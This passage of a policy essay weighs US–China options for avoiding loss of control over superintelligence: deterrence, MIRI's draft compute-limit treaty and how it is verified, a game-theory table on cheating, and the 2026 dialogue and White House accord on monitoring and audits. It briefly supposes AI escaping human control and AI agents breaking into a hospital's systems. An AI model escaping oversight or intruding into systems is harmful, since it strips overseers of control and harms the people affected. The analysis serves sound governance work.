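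Hendrycks and his co-authors propose reducing these dangers by having states spell out in advance how they would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities. These measures would help more with deliberate bids for dominance by large, visible projects than with accidents. No state chooses to lose control of an AI, so a threat can only make states more careful beforehand, and fear of an attack might lead them to hide their projects or finish them sooner. Deterrence is a reasonable fallback if states don't trust each other, but it is too unreliable to be the main plan.

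### An agreement to stop short of superintelligence

If no state could control a superintelligence, China and the United States would both be better off if neither built one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty based on this reasoning in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely. Existing AI could stay in use.

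MIRI's draft sets limits in FLOP, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably needed in 2022, and requires monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to declare it and put it in a monitored facility.

The two limits work together because a small hidden cluster would take years to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s running at a typical 40% of their top speed perform about 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, so they would need about five years. Inspectors would check the declared facilities, track chips from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. Spy agencies and whistleblowers would look for undeclared facilities.

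Limits on chips gradually stop working if researchers find ways to train models more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a training run at MIRI's limit could achieve what takes 27 times as much computing power today. MIRI would therefore also ban research that makes superintelligence easier to build. This ban is the hardest part of the treaty to verify, because people can develop ideas without a data centre, and AI systems that do research will produce more of them. MIRI concedes that progress in AI could weaken the treaty and that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

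The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has also proposed an agreement with verification, which it calls Plan A.

The obvious objection to an agreement is that China would cheat, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. How much this matters depends on the probability *q* that a cheating state could control the AI it built. Let *d* be the chance that the other side catches the cheating in time to start racing too. With the payoffs of the small game, cheating is worth 5*q* − 4 if it stays secret and 4*q* − 4 if it is caught in time, so its expected value is 5*q* − 4 − *qd*. Honesty is worth 0, so cheating is worse than honesty if *d* is above 5 − 4/*q*.

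| Cheat's confidence that it can control its AI | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 80% or less | None |
| 90% | 56% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% |

A government that was certain it could control superintelligence would cheat on an agreement to limit AI at the slightest opportunity, but one that doubted it could would need little monitoring. Evidence that AI could escape control would therefore reduce the need for inspections, as long as both governments believed it. Convincing the Chinese and American leaderships that the danger is real may be as useful as any new way of tracking chips.

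The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies can't contain risks as large as those Amodei describes. It calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next big leap in AI, with a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with broad membership would have more legitimacy. But only a few countries can build frontier AI or the chips for it, so a deal between the United States and China would have to come first or at the same time.

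### What was signed and what was only said

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments went further in 2026, but agreed to nothing that would slow AI development in either country. When Xi visited Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council both said the dialogue was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also confirmed the dialogue and the channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

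Both governments put this in writing, which makes it harder to deny later, but a promise to exchange views doesn't commit either of them to act. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged them to use the September talks to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. The announcements mention risks, but not loss of control or speed.

The incident channel could still be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly that it was an accident. This will only work if governments learn of such accidents quickly.

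The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies and President Trump signed on September 29, is more detailed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways;
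- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On December 3, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

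If the companies do this, most of the American industry will have adopted something close to Amodei's first step within four months, faster than most people would have predicted in the summer. But the accord has no Chinese signatories, and it is based on the assumption that good controls and audits are enough at whatever speed the companies choose.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but the meeting produced mostly talk. Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, neither government included that in its written statements after the talks.

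This record suggests that agreements on communication, audits and perhaps military use are feasible now. It gives no evidence that either government would accept limits on training, which neither has offered. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's refusal to slow down reflects the current state of relations more than a permanent position, and that it may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Verification tools will take years to develop, so both countries should start work before either has agreed to use them.

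### Which beliefs support which strategy

The right strategy depends on China and on whether people can control advanced AI. The table assumes that the reader wants to avoid both Chinese domination and a loss of control over AI.

| Belief about controlling superintelligence | If China will build it whatever others do | If China would hold back when the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| **Whoever builds it will almost certainly control it** | Race, with safety rules that cost days | Seek a deal, but only with near-perfect verification |
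| **Developers can control it if they have more time** | Pace within the lead, and protect the lead with chip controls and better security | Pace together, with inspections |
| **American developers can control it but Chinese ones can't** | Stay ahead, slow China's access to chips and share safety methods with Chinese developers | Pace together and share safety methods |
| **Nobody can control it** | Don't build it, try to change China's mind, and keep sabotage as a last resort | Agree to stop short of it, with verification |
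| **Nobody knows yet** | Pace within the lead and find out | Pace together while building the means to verify a halt |
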